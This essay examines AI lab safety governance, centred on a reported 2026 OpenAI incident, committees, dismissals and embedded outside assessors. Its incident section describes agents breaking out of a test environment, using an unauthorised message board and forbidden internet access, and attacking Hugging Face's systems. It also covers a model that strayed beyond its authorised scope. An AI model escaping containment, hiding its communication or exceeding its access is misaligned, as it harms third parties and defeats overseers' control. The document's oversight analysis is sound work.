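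Scandinaro had led the team for about five months. He was the third head of preparedness to leave in about two years, after Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in early 2025. Like the Pentagon's short-serving assistant secretaries, each could fairly say that a problem had started under someone else.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Two committees oversee the safety teams' work. One, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of OpenAI staff. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired it at the time. OpenAI did not name the other members.

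The group applies the Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches *High*, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model reaches *Critical*, meaning it could open up new routes, OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Under the April 2025 framework, the group is closer to a coordinator than to a regulator with a veto, because it recommends what to do and the company's leaders decide, including how much remaining risk to accept.

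The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several heads of research and safety, so some members were overseeing their own work. Altman left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In her October 2025 statement on OpenAI's restructuring, Delaware's attorney general said the committee could halt a release even if it met the company's own thresholds.

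This committee formally has the same role as the outside board in the waterworks example, but with a veto. Like that board, it is likely to hear about problems late. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That oversight is useful, but the committee could do more good if it also heard about warnings before an attack.

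The rules that both committees apply are also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Revising a document that mostly dates from 2023 makes sense, but the company is setting its own new limits, whether stricter or looser, just as the old ones have begun to cost it money.

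### The warning that did not reach the July response

The Hugging Face incident shows how a laboratory can fail to use a warning. During internal tests, OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May, when it noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and some forbidden internet access.

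More than five weeks later, on 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Staff made repairs, the tests resumed, and within a week the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The warning apparently never passed from one part of the company to another, though the published account doesn't suggest that anyone suppressed it. A central office can fix this kind of problem. With a single place to report strange behaviour by models, somebody might have connected the May observations with the July outage. But the team would have had to know that its observation was worth reporting, and the person receiving it would have needed time to read it.

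This failure supports Chen's complaint about coordination, but it doesn't show whether his merger was a good remedy. News of the merger appeared on 10 July, the day before the agents began exploiting Hugging Face's own systems. The reorganisation can't have caused the missed warning in May and had hardly any time to prevent the attack.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run (one session of training or testing a model) or approve restarting it. If one of the most severe automatic alerts goes off, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They no longer have to prove first that the danger is real, as NASA's engineers had to when they asked for pictures of Columbia's wing.

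The rule will cause some needless pauses. Suppose staff receive 100 of these alerts in a year, five of them real, and can clear 80 of the false ones within half an hour. They would pause work 20 times, 15 of them needlessly. Stopping five serious incidents could justify this, but the researchers who lost time will remember the needless pauses and may press for a longer deadline. Safety staff will then need support from senior managers.

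It also matters who approves a restart. The tests resumed in July because people thought they had fixed the problem. OpenAI has not publicly identified who can approve a restart under the new rules. If one of those officials also needs the test results, that person has a reason to accept the first plausible explanation. Requiring a second approval from someone in security or safety would make this less likely, though it would slow the work down a little.

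### A shelved model and three dismissals

In late September OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company had also paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned training run on hold.

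These decisions were expensive, particularly for a company preparing to go public. They are good evidence that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI even after the merger, which makes it harder to argue that the safety teams had become powerless.

They are weaker evidence that a safety official's objection is enough alone. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress had demanded answers, so its leaders may have had their own reasons to avoid another incident. A fairer test would be a model that makes the safety staff uneasy when no one outside is paying attention and a rival is about to launch.

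Within days of the decision, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Wang worked on the arguments and evidence OpenAI uses to show that a model is safe, and had supported a campaign to slow AI development.

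The dismissals followed an article in The Information about a supposed new design for OpenAI's models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation, says the company suspected the three employees of leaking to an outside researcher. According to Balesni, investigators named the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry. Security staff examined the employees' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

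OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising concerns. Its research leaders said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They gave no details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

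In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak, which they say damaged their own work. They write that Korbak followed the existing policies while the company was still inventing rules for outside investigators. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says she opened an executive's email by mistake, reported it within minutes, and had asked the company much earlier to remove her access. All three say they never received a written explanation.

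Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and employees who believe strongly in a cause may misjudge what they are allowed to share. But it would be easy to check whether the policies were clear, as OpenAI says, or changing week by week, as the researchers say. The Safety and Security Committee could compare the written rules from August with the messages and publish its conclusion without revealing technical secrets.

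Whoever is right, a careful employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong will probably avoid talking to outside groups or raising safety concerns at all. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do either. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI's leaders insist that critical debate happens every day.

The case also shows how Glaese's two duties can conflict. OpenAI told the Journal that she wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Glaese could reasonably want to protect trade secrets as vice-president of research and to give investigators what they needed as vice-president of safety. Because she held both jobs, researchers who disagreed with her had to go to the board or an executive above her for a second opinion.

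### How other laboratories arrange it

Anthropic gives more of the responsibility to one named person than OpenAI does. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer reviews tests of models' abilities and safeguards before approving decisions to train or release them. The chief executive must also approve these decisions. Staff can report violations to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer's conduct can go to the board.

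The arrangement makes it clear whom to question, but the officer is also involved in the work. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He presumably knew the models better than almost anyone, and as a founder he would be hard to intimidate, but he was also responsible for making the research succeed. The officer's power also depends on the policy, which Semafor reported that Anthropic loosened in February 2026 by dropping a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

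Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says that when a model shows signs of approaching a dangerous level of ability, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response. Some of these decisions may go to a council at Google itself, which is further from the laboratory. Different committees may spot different problems, but having several makes it harder for an outsider to tell who approved a bad plan.

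Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 describes a process led by senior managers. Research and product teams review the assessment of a model's risks, joined by specialists from other fields when necessary. The people who built the model therefore help to judge the evidence about it. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

At all four companies, the people who ordinarily decide whether to release a model also want the company to have good models to sell. This is hard to avoid, since somebody has to weigh safety against everything else. At NASA, the Administrator similarly settled disputes between engineers and programme managers. These documents describe how the companies intended to work in 2024 and 2025, so we can't learn from them how often anyone has used the procedures to stop a launch.

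### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, thinks laboratories should copy a model common in banking and other industries. As he explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the model assigns responsibility for risk to three groups, or lines. The first line is the research and product teams, which create the risks and have to manage them every day. The second is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third is *internal audit*, a team of employees who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

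Internal auditors report directly to the board, usually through a committee. They don't design safeguards or approve releases, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. At the waterworks, the managers would be the first line and the safety chief the second. An auditor would sample her files and tell the council whether she had followed up the skipped tests.

Schuett expects the model to help in three ways. It could reveal risks that nobody is managing, show which safety practices don't work, and give the board a better basis for questioning managers. The late-May warning at OpenAI is an example of the first. An auditor who asked every research team how it reported strange behaviour by models might have found that some teams had no clear answer.

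*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) argues for the third line, internal audit. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably in a new model, and even experts find the risks hard to assess, so directors who meet a few times a year rely heavily on what managers tell them. Auditors could give the board a more accurate picture. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would help where staff are unsure whom they may talk to.

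Auditors can check the safety office without repeating all its work. Suppose the office closes 200 reported concerns in a year, ten of which it should have kept open. If auditors re-examine 40 at random and always recognise a mistake, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. They would find only two on average, so the audit is a poor way to catch a particular dangerous model. But the board would probably learn from it that the office was closing concerns too easily.

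Schuett admits that internal audit has limits. It slows people down, senior managers can capture it, and it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last problem may be the worst in AI, because anyone who understands AI models well enough to audit the tests can probably earn more by building them. There is also little direct evidence that the three lines of defence model reduces risk. Banks used it before the financial crisis, and Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had given people a false sense of security.

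One of the commission's criticisms was that the lines had become blurred. OpenAI's merger blurs them in a similar way, since Glaese is responsible both for research that creates risks and for the staff who challenge it. Under the three lines model, the two groups could still work closely together, but a separate third line would be more important because the board can no longer count on hearing two sides from the executives.

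### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Laboratories have begun to let outsiders do some of an auditor's work. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit *embedded assessors*, people from independent organisations who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded assessors can learn things that testing a finished model would not reveal, including how staff respond when a test goes badly.

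In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. They want assessors to examine at least how a company monitors its AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began on 15 October with six METR staff, who have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

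OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine the company's largest training run, and Goodfire will help study what happens inside models during training.

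The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour |
| Talking to staff | Employees should share information, apart from a few categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must know before serious talks with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
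| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto on findings | Redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Can the assessor disclose limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the internal messages in which employees discuss their work (see Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She also said that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots.

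OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The new agreements also let them explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which is some progress. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

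The rules on interviews matter because employees often know about a problem before it appears in any document. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of what its own staff say when Apollo can't establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

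The four assessments also will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the blog thezvi points out. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying such commitments among the purposes of embedded assessment. An assessor who studies only the models could miss a failure like the one in May, when the company had the information but did not get it to the right people.

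Short visits also limit what outsiders can find. A six-week assessment that ended in mid-May 2026 would have finished before the OpenAI team noticed anything. Even with good access, outsiders need time to understand what they see. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

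Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can go directly to the committee if there is a dispute about access. Other laboratories could usefully copy this feature, because it gives directors some evidence that Glaese and other executives haven't filtered. The public will see less, so it will have to judge the committee mainly by what the company does next.

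Both companies choose their own assessors. However good the terms are, an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Transluce has tried to limit this problem by accepting no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that assessors shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic also plans to work with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for these assessments. That investment may make it difficult for Accenture to write a damning report.

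Assessors also cannot stop a run or make a company hand over a document, but a court has more power. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control and that the company put growth ahead of safety. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests OpenAI declines, and a judge or legislator who reads that list will know which documents to ask for.
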